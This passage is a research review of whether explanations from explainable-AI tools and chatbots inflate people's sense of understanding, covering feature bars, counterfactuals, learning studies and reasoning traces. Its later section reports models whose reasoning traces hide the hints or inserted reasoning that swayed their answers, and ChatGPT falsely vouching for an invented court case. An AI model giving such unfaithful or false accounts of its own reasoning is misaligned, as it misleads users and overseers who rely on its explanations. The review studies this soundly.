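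Some of the comments suggest borrowed knowledge. One data scientist admitted not fully grasping SHAP values but assumed there was a reason for showing them, since the tool was popular. Another said a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Both were trusting the tool's makers, which is often sensible. That trust would become an illusion only if it also led them to rate their *own* understanding higher, which the study didn't test.

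#### Three charts that disagreed

In *Instance-Level Explanations for Fraud Detection*, Collaris, Vink and van Wijk (2018) showed explanations to five fraud experts at a Dutch insurer. The insurer's model combined 100 random forests of 500 trees each to flag suspicious sick-leave insurance policies. The researchers explained its predictions with feature bars, curves showing how the output changed as one input varied, and simplified rules. The bars came from the structure of the trees and were not Shapley values.

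The three methods ranked different inputs as most important. The experts still trusted the explanations and did not question them, "even when provoked", and neither did the insurer's data science teams. Collaris and colleagues suggest an illusion of explanatory depth, but this is only a guess because they didn't ask anyone to rate or explain anything. The experts may have cared more about finding fraud quickly than about how the model worked.

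These methods can disagree even when none of them is faulty. In the bank model that requires either a steady job or a clean record, each input has a bar of 0.5, but removing only one changes nothing, and a curve for either would be flat. Most of the curves in the insurer's case were almost flat because the model relied on combinations of inputs. An expert who understood what the bars and curves measured could have inferred this from the contradiction.

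The experts also made a mistake about fraud itself, rather than about the system, when they took the explanations to show what causes it. The explanations showed only what had affected the model's score.

#### When bars are not persuasive

Some professionals find feature bars hard to follow. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what explanations the EU's data protection law requires, experts described SHAP plots as confusing or "too difficult for me", and two thought the plots might mislead. One expert said they usually understood text better than plots. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tests whether adding text written by a language model raises perceived understanding of such charts.

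Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, gave 23 data scientists SHAP plots for a model trained on Titanic passenger data. Novices used the plots to guide their whole exploration, while experts used them to check particular ideas. On ten multiple-choice questions about the data and model, novices got 80.9% right and experts 74.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few people. Both groups rated their confidence at about 6 out of 7.

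These data scientists were right about three-quarters of the time, so their high confidence looks less misplaced than it did in Kaur and colleagues' study. But they could use the plots or any other tools while answering. Like Lawson's non-experts with a bicycle in view, they may have done well because they could look up what they needed.

#### Following advice is not the same as feeling informed

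He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) also blame the illusion for their results in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, a study of 306 people who judged loan applications. Participants decided first on their own, then again after seeing advice from a model that was right 70% of the time. Some saw only the advice. Others could also open five kinds of explanation, including SHAP bars, on a dashboard or through a chat.

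| | Advice only | Advice and dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision agreed with the model | 74% | 86% |
| Switched to the model's answer after disagreeing | 31% | 57% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the model was wrong | 57% | 29% |
| Final decision was correct | 62% | 65% |

The explanations made people follow the model much more often, including when it was wrong, without a statistically significant gain in accuracy. But no participants rated their understanding, explained the model and then rated their understanding again. People may follow advice because it seems well supported, even if they know they don't understand how the model arrived at it. The dashboard offered five kinds of explanation, so the effect can't be attributed to the bars specifically.

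### Bars or counterfactuals?

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the output, such as "with £200 less debt, the loan would have been approved". It can distinguish models that the bars can't. The model that needs both a steady job and a clean record would reject the applicant who has both if she lost either one, while the model that needs only one would reject her only if she lost both. But a counterfactual doesn't show how much each input contributed, and it describes only one way to get a different result.

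Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, compared these two kinds of explanation and two others in an experiment on models that predicted disease risk. Each of the 200 participants judged two statements about each explanation: one that the explanation showed to be true or false, and one that went beyond it, so the right answer was "cannot infer". The bars showed how important each input was to the model overall, but not whether it raised or lowered the predicted risk, and they were not Shapley values.

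People judged the first kind of statement correctly 68% of the time with bars and 53% with counterfactuals, and they found the bars easier to understand. For the second kind, people recognised that they couldn't infer the answer 39% of the time with counterfactuals and significantly less often with bars. Those who read too much into the bars were more confident than those who didn't.

One statement about the bars was that a higher body mass index and more insulin would increase the predicted risk of diabetes. A bar without a direction can't show this, but the claim sounds medically plausible. People may have relied on what they already believed about diabetes. Schuff and colleagues suspected something similar in their study of restaurant reviews.

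Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easier to understand are also easier to over-interpret, but the result could have other causes. The statements differed between the kinds of explanation, so those about bars may have been more tempting. Someone baffled by a counterfactual might also choose "cannot infer" out of confusion and get credit for it. Less confident people chose that answer only slightly more often than average, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out for counterfactuals in particular.

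In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of loan decisions, people likewise reported understanding counterfactuals less well than feature-based explanations. But Xuan and colleagues cite an experiment in which showing people the inner workings of a university admissions algorithm, in a form similar to feature bars, improved their tested understanding but not their perceived understanding.

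#### The opposite prediction

Researchers planning a laboratory experiment in 2026 will show participants either feature importance or counterfactuals. They expect counterfactuals to produce the stronger illusion, reasoning that counterfactuals are simpler and more intuitive and may not reflect how the model works. They expect experts in the subject to be less susceptible. They will measure the illusion as the difference between perceived and tested understanding, which is better than using a drop in ratings.

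The evidence so far gives little support to the premise that counterfactuals feel more intuitive than feature bars. Counterfactuals could still produce the larger illusion, as predicted, because the illusion is the gap between how well people think they understand and how well they do on a test. Suppose people rated their understanding 5 with bars and scored the equivalent of 4, but rated it 4 with counterfactuals and scored the equivalent of 2. The gap would be 1 point for bars and 2 for counterfactuals.

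With only these two groups, the experiment could show which explanation leaves the larger gap, but not whether either one makes the gap larger than it would be without an explanation. The result could also depend on the test, because questions about what would change a decision favour people who have seen counterfactuals, and questions about which input mattered most favour people who have seen bars. A fair test would include both kinds of question and score them separately.

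#### Are feature bars mechanistic?

The planned experiment treats feature importance as a mechanistic explanation because it shows how much each input contributes to the output. This is partly justified, because SHAP bars reflect real effects on the output. SHAP calculates each contribution by changing inputs and recording what the model does. The bars in Collaris and colleagues' study came even closer to the mechanism. For each tree, the method followed a case from top to bottom and credited every change in the estimated chance of fraud to the input the tree checked at that point.

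Mechanistic understanding means knowing how the parts of a thing act on one another, and Shapley bars leave that out. Three bank models with different rules had identical bars. Chromik and colleagues describe SHAP as a method that ignores how a model is built and looks for regularities in its inputs and outputs. Collaris and colleagues' method used the structure of the decision trees but averaged the results over thousands of them, which removed the conditions under which each input had mattered.

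The exception is a model that only adds up contributions from its inputs, like the additive models in Kaur and colleagues' study. The chart shows those contributions, so it leaves out nothing about how the inputs combine. Bars for such a model can fairly be called "mechanistic", but the same display would be misleading for a random forest. Viewers usually can't tell from the bars which kind of model they have.

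Zemla and Corral's pictures of parts exposed a mechanism and lowered ratings of understanding. Ratings rose when Chromik and colleagues added shading, which suggests that feature bars don't expose a mechanism in the same way. Perhaps inputs such as income and credit history seem to have obvious roles, like the trigger and nozzle of a clear water gun. People know why a lender would care about missed payments, and may not notice that they have learned nothing about how the model uses that information.

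An experiment could test this with the bank models. Two equal groups would see the same applicant and the same two bars of 0.5, but one group's bars would come from the model that needs both inputs and the other's from the model that adds them up. A control group would see only the output. All three groups would then predict the output without the clean credit record and say how sure they were. The bars don't show which model produced them, so if people who saw them were surer than the control group, they would be overrating what the bars had taught them.

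## Chatbots that explain a subject: experiments on learners

A chatbot can give a correct and complete explanation of how a zipper works, whereas saliency maps and feature bars usually leave out most of what a model does. People who read the chatbot's explanation may still overestimate how much they have learned.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports that in surveys, about half of students say chatbots improve their learning. They may be right, but students who have just read a clear explanation can't easily judge how much of it they will retain after closing the chat.

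### The same texts, with and without a chatbot

Aslanov and Felmer (2025), in *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*, tested the illusion directly with 102 university students and four general-knowledge questions, such as how zippers work. ChatGPT wrote a detailed explanation for each question before the experiment. One group then asked a customised ChatGPT the questions and received the prepared explanations. Another group read the same explanations on a screen without knowing where they came from, and a control group read nothing.

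The students rated from 1 to 7 how good an explanation they could give, then wrote their explanations and rated those. Ratings fell most in the chatbot group, by 0.54 points more than among the readers (*p* = .030) and by 0.90 points more than in the control group (*p* < .001). Both differences have a standard error of 0.25, so the true difference between the chatbot group and the readers could plausibly be anything from almost zero to about one point. By subtraction, the readers' ratings fell about 0.36 points more than the control group's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

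The chatbot group also wrote shorter explanations than the readers. *Overconfidence without Understanding*, a preprint about the same experiment, reports that the chatbot group's explanations were also less accurate, based on coders' evaluations and text measures such as range of vocabulary. This is more convincing than a drop in ratings alone because it shows that the chatbot group had less reason to be confident.

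The chatbot group's larger drop in self-ratings doesn't show that the chatbot made students more confident. Suppose the readers predict a 5 and then give their finished explanations a 4. If the chatbot group predicts 5.5 and ends at 4, the chatbot has inflated their confidence. If they predict 5 and end at 3.5, they were no more confident than the readers but learned less and didn't realise it. In both cases, their ratings fall by 0.5 more than the readers' do. Since the chatbot group did write worse explanations, I expect the second case is at least part of what happened.

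Poor learning and high confidence can have different causes, and the design narrows down both.

### What the shared texts rule out

Both groups read the same facts in the same words, so smoother prose, more impressive terms or a neater outline from ChatGPT can't explain why the chatbot group overrated itself more. Label confusion, level confusion and fluent wording may have inflated ratings in both groups, but they don't explain the difference.

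The groups still differed in two ways, since students in the chatbot group asked for the explanations and knew that ChatGPT had supplied them. Asking might matter because it could make students feel that they came up with the explanation themselves, as people who searched the internet may have felt in Eliseev and Marsh's work. But typing "How do zippers work?" into a chatbot takes even less work than choosing search terms and a page, so students would have little reason to feel this way.

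Knowing the source could matter because students who have just had an instant answer from ChatGPT may treat what it can supply as their own knowledge, while readers of an unsigned text have no particular source to count on. This borrowed knowledge explains students' high predictions more easily than their poor explanations. But students who expect to be able to ask again may also read less carefully, which would account for both.

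Lack of rehearsal does not easily explain why the chatbot group's ratings dropped more. None of the three groups practised explaining anything before the first rating, so a lack of practice could have inflated everyone's ratings without causing that difference. It explains the difference only if the readers rehearsed more in their heads, for example by pausing to check that they could follow how the slider closes the teeth.

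A follow-up experiment could vary the two differences separately. Half the students would ask for each text and half would receive it without asking, and within each half, only some would learn that ChatGPT wrote it. As with internet search, the researchers could test for borrowed knowledge by telling some chatbot users that they are about to lose access. They could also record how long everyone spends reading. An experiment with a customised ChatGPT that returns fixed texts can't show what happens when students can ask follow-up questions, which might fill gaps in their understanding or just make the conversation more satisfying.

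### Chatbot users who say they learned less

*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), by Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun of the University of Pennsylvania, compared chatbots with ordinary web search in seven experiments with 10,462 participants. In the first experiment, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted to plant a vegetable garden. They used either Google or ChatGPT to learn how, then wrote the friend advice.

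People who used ChatGPT felt that they learned less than people who used web search, Melumad reports in *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*. They should have felt that they learned more if chatbots simply inflated people's confidence. They also put less effort into the advice they wrote, which was shorter, less factual and more generic. When 1,501 other people judged such advice without knowing which tool the writers had used, they rated the chatbot users' advice lower, according to Price (2025) in *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article*.

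ChatGPT might have given people a narrower range of facts than Google did. *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a second experiment, with 1,979 people, that controlled for this. Everyone typed a single query and received the same prepared results, either as linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. Another experiment had everyone use Google and compared its standard results with its AI Overview. The differences remained in both experiments.

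Melumad thinks the cause is that people who search have to open pages, interpret them and fit them together, whereas a summary does that work for its readers. *Easy Come, Easy Go?* (Yang, Shin and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar trade-off between getting answers efficiently and processing them deeply. Adding web links to the chatbot's summaries didn't help. In that experiment, with about 800 participants, only about one in four clicked on a link, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow*.

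The advice is an imperfect test of what participants knew, because someone who knows a lot about gardens can still put little effort into writing it. Hedrih notes that participants' pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice. The friend was also imaginary, although later experiments found the same pattern for topics that mattered to the participants personally.

#### Can people feel they learned less and still overrate themselves?

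Melumad and Yun's result seems to contradict Aslanov and Felmer's, but the two can both be right, because perceived and tested understanding can fall together. In this invented example, both groups have been tested on the same seven-point scale:

| How people learned | Perceived understanding | Tested understanding | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Chatbot | 4.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

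The chatbot users rate their understanding lower than the searchers rate theirs. They do understand less, but they haven't lowered their ratings enough to match. Melumad and Yun didn't measure the gap between rated and actual understanding, so we can't tell from their experiments whether it grew.

The comparison groups also differed. Aslanov and Felmer compared a chatbot with plain reading, while Melumad and Yun compared it with web search, which also makes people more confident that they can explain things. Chatbots could therefore inflate confidence more than reading does but less than searching. No published experiment appears to have compared all three using the same questions and ratings.

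The participants didn't judge quite the same thing, either. Someone who has spent two minutes with a summary might naturally say "I didn't learn much" and still feel able to explain the topic. Planting a vegetable garden is also largely a procedure, and people judge their knowledge of everyday procedures fairly well. A question about why plants need nitrogen might have produced a different result.

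Still, the experiments cast some doubt on two of the proposed causes. If people took ease as a sign of learning, the chatbot's easy summaries should have made them feel they had learned more. Perhaps they judged by effort or time instead. Chatbot users also felt less ownership of the advice they wrote, according to Hedrih, which is some evidence against the idea that they mistake the chatbot's knowledge for their own. That evidence isn't decisive, because people can feel little ownership of a piece of writing and still believe they understand its subject.

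In other comparisons, people report learning more from a chatbot. *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (2026) compared a chatbot with an essay and a game, and participants said they had learned more from the chatbot than from the game (*p* = .005). Whether people report learning more from a chatbot seems to depend a good deal on what it is compared with.

### Whether people learn less from chatbots

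The illusion depends on how much people learn as well as how confident they feel, and the evidence on learning is mixed. In *More polished, not necessarily more learned*, undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported more cognitive engagement but did worse on a test than students who used traditional methods. This is close to what an illusion of understanding would produce, though feeling engaged is different from feeling that one understands.

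Marois, Lavallée and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and Engaging With AI*, describe an earlier experiment in which people read an article, wrote a summary and answered five recall questions. Compared with people who worked alone, those who had AI help with the summary recalled about 25% less, and those who only had a chatbot guide their reading recalled 12% less. The loss was larger when the AI took over the writing, the part of the task most like explaining.

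Marois and colleagues had 60 people write short answers to 12 questions, such as what environmental challenges sea turtles face. Half used the web, and half used a chatbot and could check its answers online. About half an hour after the last question, everyone took a surprise memory test without any help. The chatbot reduced mental workload, but the two groups did about equally well on the test.

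With 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Participants were also tested on single facts, such as one human activity that harms turtles, and people can remember a fact without being able to explain it. But both groups had to write 75 to 100 words in answer to every question. Unless they copied their answers, they practised putting the material into words, which participants in Aslanov and Felmer's experiment did only after their first rating. Marois and colleagues also found that memory scores were related to how people used the tools, including whether they verified the chatbot's answers.

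*Search or Chat?* (2026), a preregistered study of 194 people learning about debated topics, likewise found no significant difference between a chatbot and a search engine in critical reasoning or in how far people expanded their arguments. Chatbot users spent more time with their tool than searchers did, the reverse of what Melumad and Yun found. If search is better for learning because of its friction and the time it takes, a chatbot that holds people's attention may be at less of a disadvantage. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) found that longer conversations with a chatbot were associated with greater gains in knowledge among more reflective users, but not clearly among less reflective ones. The study assigned neither reflectiveness nor conversation length, so this doesn't show that talking longer would help.

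### Study guides with missing words

*Effects of Artificial Intelligence Generated Study Tools on Learning and Metacomprehension* (Klopukh, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Maryland, provides the best evidence that an AI-written text need not increase overconfidence. In the study, 273 undergraduates read six passages on subjects such as volcanoes and monetary policy, with five minutes for each. They rated their understanding of each passage and predicted what percentage of test questions they would get right.

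They then had another five minutes with each passage. One group only re-read it. Another saw it beside a study guide written by ChatGPT, and a third saw it beside a version of the guide with 20 words or short phrases missing, which they could fill in by choosing from four options for each. Everyone rated themselves again and took a multiple-choice test.

| How students studied | Perceived understanding (1 to 7) | Predicted score | Actual score | Overconfidence |
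|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-reading | 4.6, then 5.1 | 60%, then 66% | 54% | 5 points, then 11 |
| Plain guide | 4.5, then 5.1 | 59%, then 67% | 52% | 8 points, then 15 |
| Guide with blanks | 4.6, then 4.7 | 60%, then 60% | 54% | 6 points, then 6 |

(The first three columns of figures are averages over the six passages. Overconfidence comes from Klopukh's statistical model, so it can differ slightly from the predicted score minus the actual one.)

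A second look at the material made students in the first two groups more confident, and more overconfident. Students who filled in the blanks were as overconfident afterwards as before, so the blanks seem to have stopped overconfidence from growing. Klopukh describes the blanks as reducing overconfidence, which is true only in comparison with the other groups. The blanks didn't raise overall test scores, although they helped somewhat with questions whose answers had appeared in them.

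The plain guide in Klopukh's experiment also helps interpret Aslanov and Felmer's. Students knew that ChatGPT had written the guide, yet after adjusting for their first predictions, their overconfidence did not differ reliably from that of students who only re-read. Trust in AI also had no clear relation to overconfidence. Knowing that a text comes from ChatGPT may therefore not be enough to inflate people's confidence, which would make asking for the text, or expecting to be able to ask again, a likelier cause. The comparison is loose, because Klopukh's students had the original passage in front of them and did not converse with a chatbot.

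#### Is filling in blanks a form of rehearsal?

Lack of rehearsal is a natural explanation for the benefit. Someone re-reading a passage about volcanoes recognises every sentence, but if they have to choose the missing word, they may hesitate or find that two options look equally good, and learn that they know less than they thought. On average, students filled in about 17 of the 20 blanks and got about 14 right, so most had some opportunity to notice that they were having difficulty.

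But filling in the blanks also took up time that the other groups spent reading. Students who ran out of time with three blanks left may have felt less prepared just because they hadn't finished. Or a hard task may have lowered their confidence in general, much as explaining how a helicopter works lowers people's ratings of how well they understand zippers.

If the blanks had helped students recognize which passages they understood poorly, their ratings should also have become better at ranking the passages by how well they understood them. Klopukh measured this with the correlation between each student's ratings and test scores across the six passages. It stayed at 0.31 for the group with blanks, but fell from 0.26 to 0.17 for the group that re-read and from 0.21 to 0.18 for the group with the plain guide. The blanks may have prevented a decline in students' ability to rank the passages,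 but they didn't improve it, and the evidence for a difference from the plain guide is weak.

Choosing from four options also doesn't require students to explain a mechanism. A student who picks "siphon" to complete a sentence about toilets has practised a label, and might become more confident without knowing what a siphon does. In Rozenblit and Keil's account, people lack a record of *past* failures to judge by. Klopukh's students got fresh evidence about the passage in front of them, but that doesn't show that practice on volcanoes would help them judge better how well they understand monetary policy.

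A chatbot could provide a closer test by asking students to explain a zipper in their own words before they rate their understanding. A comparison group would spend the same time choosing the names of the zipper's parts. Both groups would then read about a lock, without practice, and rate how well they could explain it. If the students who had explained the zipper judged their understanding of the lock more accurately, the practice would have done more than expose a gap in their knowledge of zippers. The researchers could also borrow a question from *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, which asks students to estimate their own test score and the score they would have got under the opposite condition. Comparing the difference between those estimates with the measured effect would show whether students know how the practice affected their scores.

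## Chatbots that explain their own answers: experiments on rationales and reasoning traces

People can check a chatbot's explanation of a zipper against a real zipper, but they can't check its explanation of its own answer in the same way, because they can't see the calculation that produced the answer. The chatbot may give good reasons for believing an answer even if those reasons played no part in producing it.

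Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a rationale is just more output. When asked why it gave an answer, a chatbot generates its reply the same way it generated the answer, by predicting one piece of text after another. It doesn't use a record of the training data, weights or internal activity behind the answer. Asking for the answer and the explanation in one message doesn't change this. Saliency maps and SHAP bars leave a lot out, but they do come from calculations on the model.

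Sarkar's example is the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that one of them "is a real case" and appeared in legal databases.

Sarkar's argument assumes that a chatbot explaining an answer has no access to how it produced that answer. This may be only partly true. Chatbots usually reuse internal values computed for the earlier text of a conversation, so some information about how the answer arose could carry over into the explanation, though this isn't guaranteed.

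Unlike a rationale, a reasoning trace is written before the answer, so it can affect the answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment that inserted short pieces of reasoning into the traces of three models. Across 45,000 samples, the insertions reliably changed the models' answers, but the models generally didn't acknowledge this influence.

Traces can also leave out influences that come from the user's question. The same paper cites Turpin and colleagues, who found in 2023 that models gave biased answers without mentioning the bias in their reasoning. *Reasoning for No Reason* describes later work at Anthropic, in which Yanda Chen and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers. The hints swayed the models, but their traces often didn't mention the hints.

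### A true list that leaves out the cause

Suppose Omar asks a chatbot to choose between two toilets, A and B. He pastes in both specifications and mentions which toilet his sister recommends. He then repeats the request in two new conversations, changing only the remark about his sister.

| What Omar says about his sister | The chatbot's choice | The reasons it gives |
|---|---|---|
| She recommends A | A | Uses less water, has a longer guarantee |
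| She recommends B | B | Flushes more quietly, has cheaper spare parts |
| Nothing | B | Flushes more quietly, has cheaper spare parts |

Chatbots can answer the same question differently each time, so Omar would need to repeat each version many times. If each version always gets the same answer, and removing the sister's recommendation changes the choice to B, then her recommendation decided the first answer, even though the chatbot's reasons never mention her.

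Both reasons for choosing A are true, and Omar may have learned something useful about toilets. But if he read only the first reply, he would probably conclude that the chatbot prioritises saving water. He would then wrongly expect it to choose A for a neighbour who pasted in the same specifications without mentioning a sister. A true explanation can therefore have low faithfulness and leave someone worse at predicting the system.

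This mistake is easy to make because "why" is ambiguous. "Why did the chatbot choose A?" can mean "What makes A a good choice?" or "What made the chatbot choose it?" The chatbot's list of reasons answers the first question, but Omar may take it as an answer to the second. This resembles mistaking what a device does for how it works. When people listed reasons for supporting or opposing a policy, they didn't discover how poorly they understood how it worked, and reading a chatbot's reasons may be no more revealing.

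The text could also hide how unclear an explanation's end point is. Someone explaining a zipper may get stuck before the teeth lock, but a rationale leads smoothly to "so choose A", the kind of answer the reader was looking for. Labels could add to the effect, because a chatbot that writes that it "weighed the specifications" has named a process without describing it. Fluency could matter too, because chatbots write clear, orderly prose.

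These possible causes come from looking at the text, and most experiments on rationales can't confirm them because they measured something other than perceived understanding. The toilet example shows how the measures differ:

| Measure | What it would look like for Omar | How it could rise without an illusion |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived understanding | "I understand how the chatbot chose." | The explanation really helps him predict its choices |
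| Confidence | "I'm sure I bought the right toilet." | He thinks the chatbot is usually right |
| Trust | "I can depend on this chatbot." | It has served him well, as a good plumber might |
| Reliance | He buys the toilet it chose | He has nothing better to go on |
| Perceived competence | "It knows a lot about toilets." | It does know a lot |

Only perceived understanding is directly relevant to the illusion of explanatory depth. Omar could give high ratings on the other four and readily admit that he has no idea how the chatbot works.

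### Understanding one model through another model's words

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked people about the first of these. They recruited high school graduates who knew some maths, physics and chemistry but could rarely solve problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, a model whose full reasoning traces are public. Half the answers were wrong. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups, which saw different explanations or none.

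After each problem, people said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They also judged whether the answer was right.

| What people saw with the answer | Said it helped them understand how the AI got there | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 56.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% |
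| Summary of the trace | 64.0% | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer, written afterwards | 83.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against, written afterwards | 72.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% |

After R1 had answered, a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments in the last two rows, so they could not be a record of what had happened inside R1. Yet people most often credited the one-sided argument with helping them understand how the AI reached its answer, and least often credited the trace that R1 had produced while working out its answer.

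This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing that rationales cause the illusion. It isn't conclusive, because someone who now understood the physics might have said yes without thinking much about R1. Participants also didn't have to predict R1's answer to a new problem, so we don't know how well the groups understood R1.

Two of the same researchers had found a similar pattern a year earlier. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) showed 100 people five questions with answers and one of four kinds of reasoning. People rated the statement "I understood the reasoning followed by the model" at 3.46 out of 5 for R1's full traces, against 4.55 for summaries of those traces and 4.27 for explanations written afterwards.

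A program produced the fourth kind by extracting the relevant facts from the passage. These short, correct texts scored 4.86 for helping people understand why the model reached its conclusion, the highest reported rating for that question. As in the later study, people felt they understood a model from text that its own reasoning had not produced.

Fluency would explain why people rated the full traces lowest. Readers rated the traces' mental demand at 4.65 out of 5, and the summaries' at 2.87. The result also resembles Zemla and Corral's finding that people rate their understanding lower when they see a device's parts, although a trace doesn't expose a model's weights or calculations. But Bhambri and colleagues didn't test readers' understanding, so readers may have been right that they followed the summaries better than the long traces.

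#### Do people know which reasoning they can follow?

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared people's ratings with their results on a test. Fifty people saw GPT-5's answers in six formats, ranging from a bare answer to reasoning organised around a plan, a series of subproblems or a template. For the test, the researchers planted one error in some of the texts and asked people to find it.

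People rated plain step-by-step reasoning easiest to understand, at 4.12 out of 5. They also did best with it, locating 95.5% of the planted errors and reporting errors in only 7.7% of correct texts. For this format, perceived understanding matched tested understanding.

The agreement was weaker elsewhere. People rated the subproblem format harder to understand, at 3.28, yet located 90.5% of its errors. The format with a plan got the most votes for overall favourite, but people located only 57.1% of its errors and saw mistakes in 19.2% of correct texts. A visible plan may make reasoning look better organised without making it easier to check. However, each percentage is based on few judgements. Finding a faulty step also tests whether people understand the written argument, not whether they understand what made GPT-5 give its answer.

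#### Turning feature bars into prose

Rewriting feature bars as prose avoids part of Sarkar's objection, because the bars come from calculations on the model being explained. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Martens and colleagues that compared SHAP output with stories a language model wrote from it. General users found the stories more convincing in 93% of cases. They also tended to do much better when tested on their understanding of the model's reasoning, so if they felt they understood it better, they may have been right.

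The prose still omits whatever the bars omit. Bars of 0.5 for a steady job and 0.5 for a clean record would be written up as "both mattered equally", and the reader wouldn't know whether the bank's model requires both or just one. Readers may miss this gap more easily in a sentence that sounds complete than in a chart they find confusing.

Lukassen and colleagues found no improvement when they added prose to SHAP values for an energy-forecasting model. In their first experiment, language models standing in for human readers estimated how large the forecasting model's error would be. They got 41.7% right with SHAP values and performance figures, and 39.2% when they also had the prose. Because the judges weren't human, the experiment can suggest what to test in people, but it can't show that prose gives people an illusion.

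### Believing that the system can see colours

An explanation can also mislead people about what a system can do. Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Competence*, tested this with systems that answer questions about pictures. The researchers sometimes gave a system the picture in greyscale but always showed participants the colour version. They used only pictures for which a system answered correctly in colour and wrongly in greyscale, so the missing colour was known to cause the errors.

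In one case, a system given a greyscale photo said the season was autumn "because the trees are green and the grass is dry". It could not have detected green in that image, but the explanation sounded plausible to anyone looking at the colour photo, because the trees in it were green.

Sieker and colleagues showed 80 people only a system's answers, and showed another 80 its explanations too. They expected the explanations to help people notice that the system couldn't recognise colours, but explanations generally increased people's ratings of its competence, regardless of how well it had performed.

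This result mainly concerns perceived competence, but it also suggests poor understanding, since understanding a system includes knowing that it can't recognise colours. To test for the illusion itself, the researchers could have asked people to rate how well they understood what information the system used, and then to predict its answers about new pictures. If explanations raised the ratings without improving the predictions, they would have made people overrate their understanding. The systems were built specifically to answer questions about pictures and explain their answers, so the size of the effect may be different for general-purpose chatbots.

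### Confident about one's score

*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) measured confidence much more thoroughly than understanding. In its preregistered experiment, 559 people used a chatbot to solve ten logic problems like those in the LSAT, the US law school admission test. One group saw only the chatbot's answers. Another saw a summary of its reasoning with each answer, and a third saw a full reasoning trace before pressing a button to reveal the answer.

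Everyone then estimated how many problems they had solved correctly. The researchers promised a bonus for an accurate estimate, so people had a reason not to overstate their scores.

| | Answer only | Summary with the answer | Full trace before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated number correct | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Actual number correct | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |
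| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Interest and excitement (−3 to +3) | 0.73 | 1.31 | 1.32 |

(The overestimates come from unrounded scores.)

People overestimated their scores by 1.74 problems even when they saw no reasoning. Summaries raised trust and made the interaction more appealing, but people solved no more problems with them. People who saw summaries overestimated their scores by 0.22 problems more than the answer-only group did, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = .546).

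The full-trace group overestimated its scores the most because its members expected to get about as many problems right as the answer-only group but got fewer right. The experiment can't show that longer reasoning caused the worse scores, because the groups differed in other ways. The full-trace group's traces came from gpt-oss-20b, while the other two groups used GPT-5. Both models answered five of the ten problems correctly, but they may have written in different styles. Only the full-trace group had to press a button to see the answer.

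#### Does a pleasant interaction make people overconfident?

Fernandes and colleagues tested whether trust or the appeal of the interaction could explain the overestimates. Both forms of reasoning raised trust and appeal. When they put both measures into one model, appeal was still related to overestimation and trust was not. For the summaries, the estimated effect on overestimation through appeal was 0.066 standard deviations, only about 0.13 of a problem out of ten.

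They think fluency is responsible because people take a smooth explanation as a sign that they themselves have reasoned well. The questionnaire only weakly supports this. Its measure of appeal covered interest, excitement and novelty, while a separate measure covered clarity and ease of use, which seem closer to fluency. Summaries barely changed the second measure, which was 0.94 with summaries and 0.89 with answers alone. Cause and effect might also be reversed. People rated the interaction only after finishing all ten problems, so those who believed they had done well may have remembered it more fondly.

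Even a strong effect on estimated scores would not have shown that people thought they understood the chatbot. In the full-trace group, 35% mainly took the model's answers, including one person who "just followed exactly what it suggested". Someone who does this and expects eight right answers may be overrating the chatbot rather than their own understanding. Another person said the model "guided me step by step" and made them more confident in choosing an answer. That sounds more like the illusion, but the person may have actually understood the problem better.

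*Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) reports on earlier work by the same group, in which 246 people using ChatGPT estimated that they had solved about 17 of 20 LSAT problems, when they had solved about 13. The researchers suggested the illusion of explanatory depth as one possible reason. But the study leaves a similar gap, because they measured how well people judged their scores and did not ask them to explain the logic and re-rate their understanding.

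#### Confidence that may be deserved

In other experiments, explanations improved performance as well as confidence. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions with and without explanations from a language model. Explanations raised their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. They rated confidence on a four-point scale, so the difference between the two percentages doesn't show whether they became overconfident. But their greater confidence is easier to justify because they also got more answers right.

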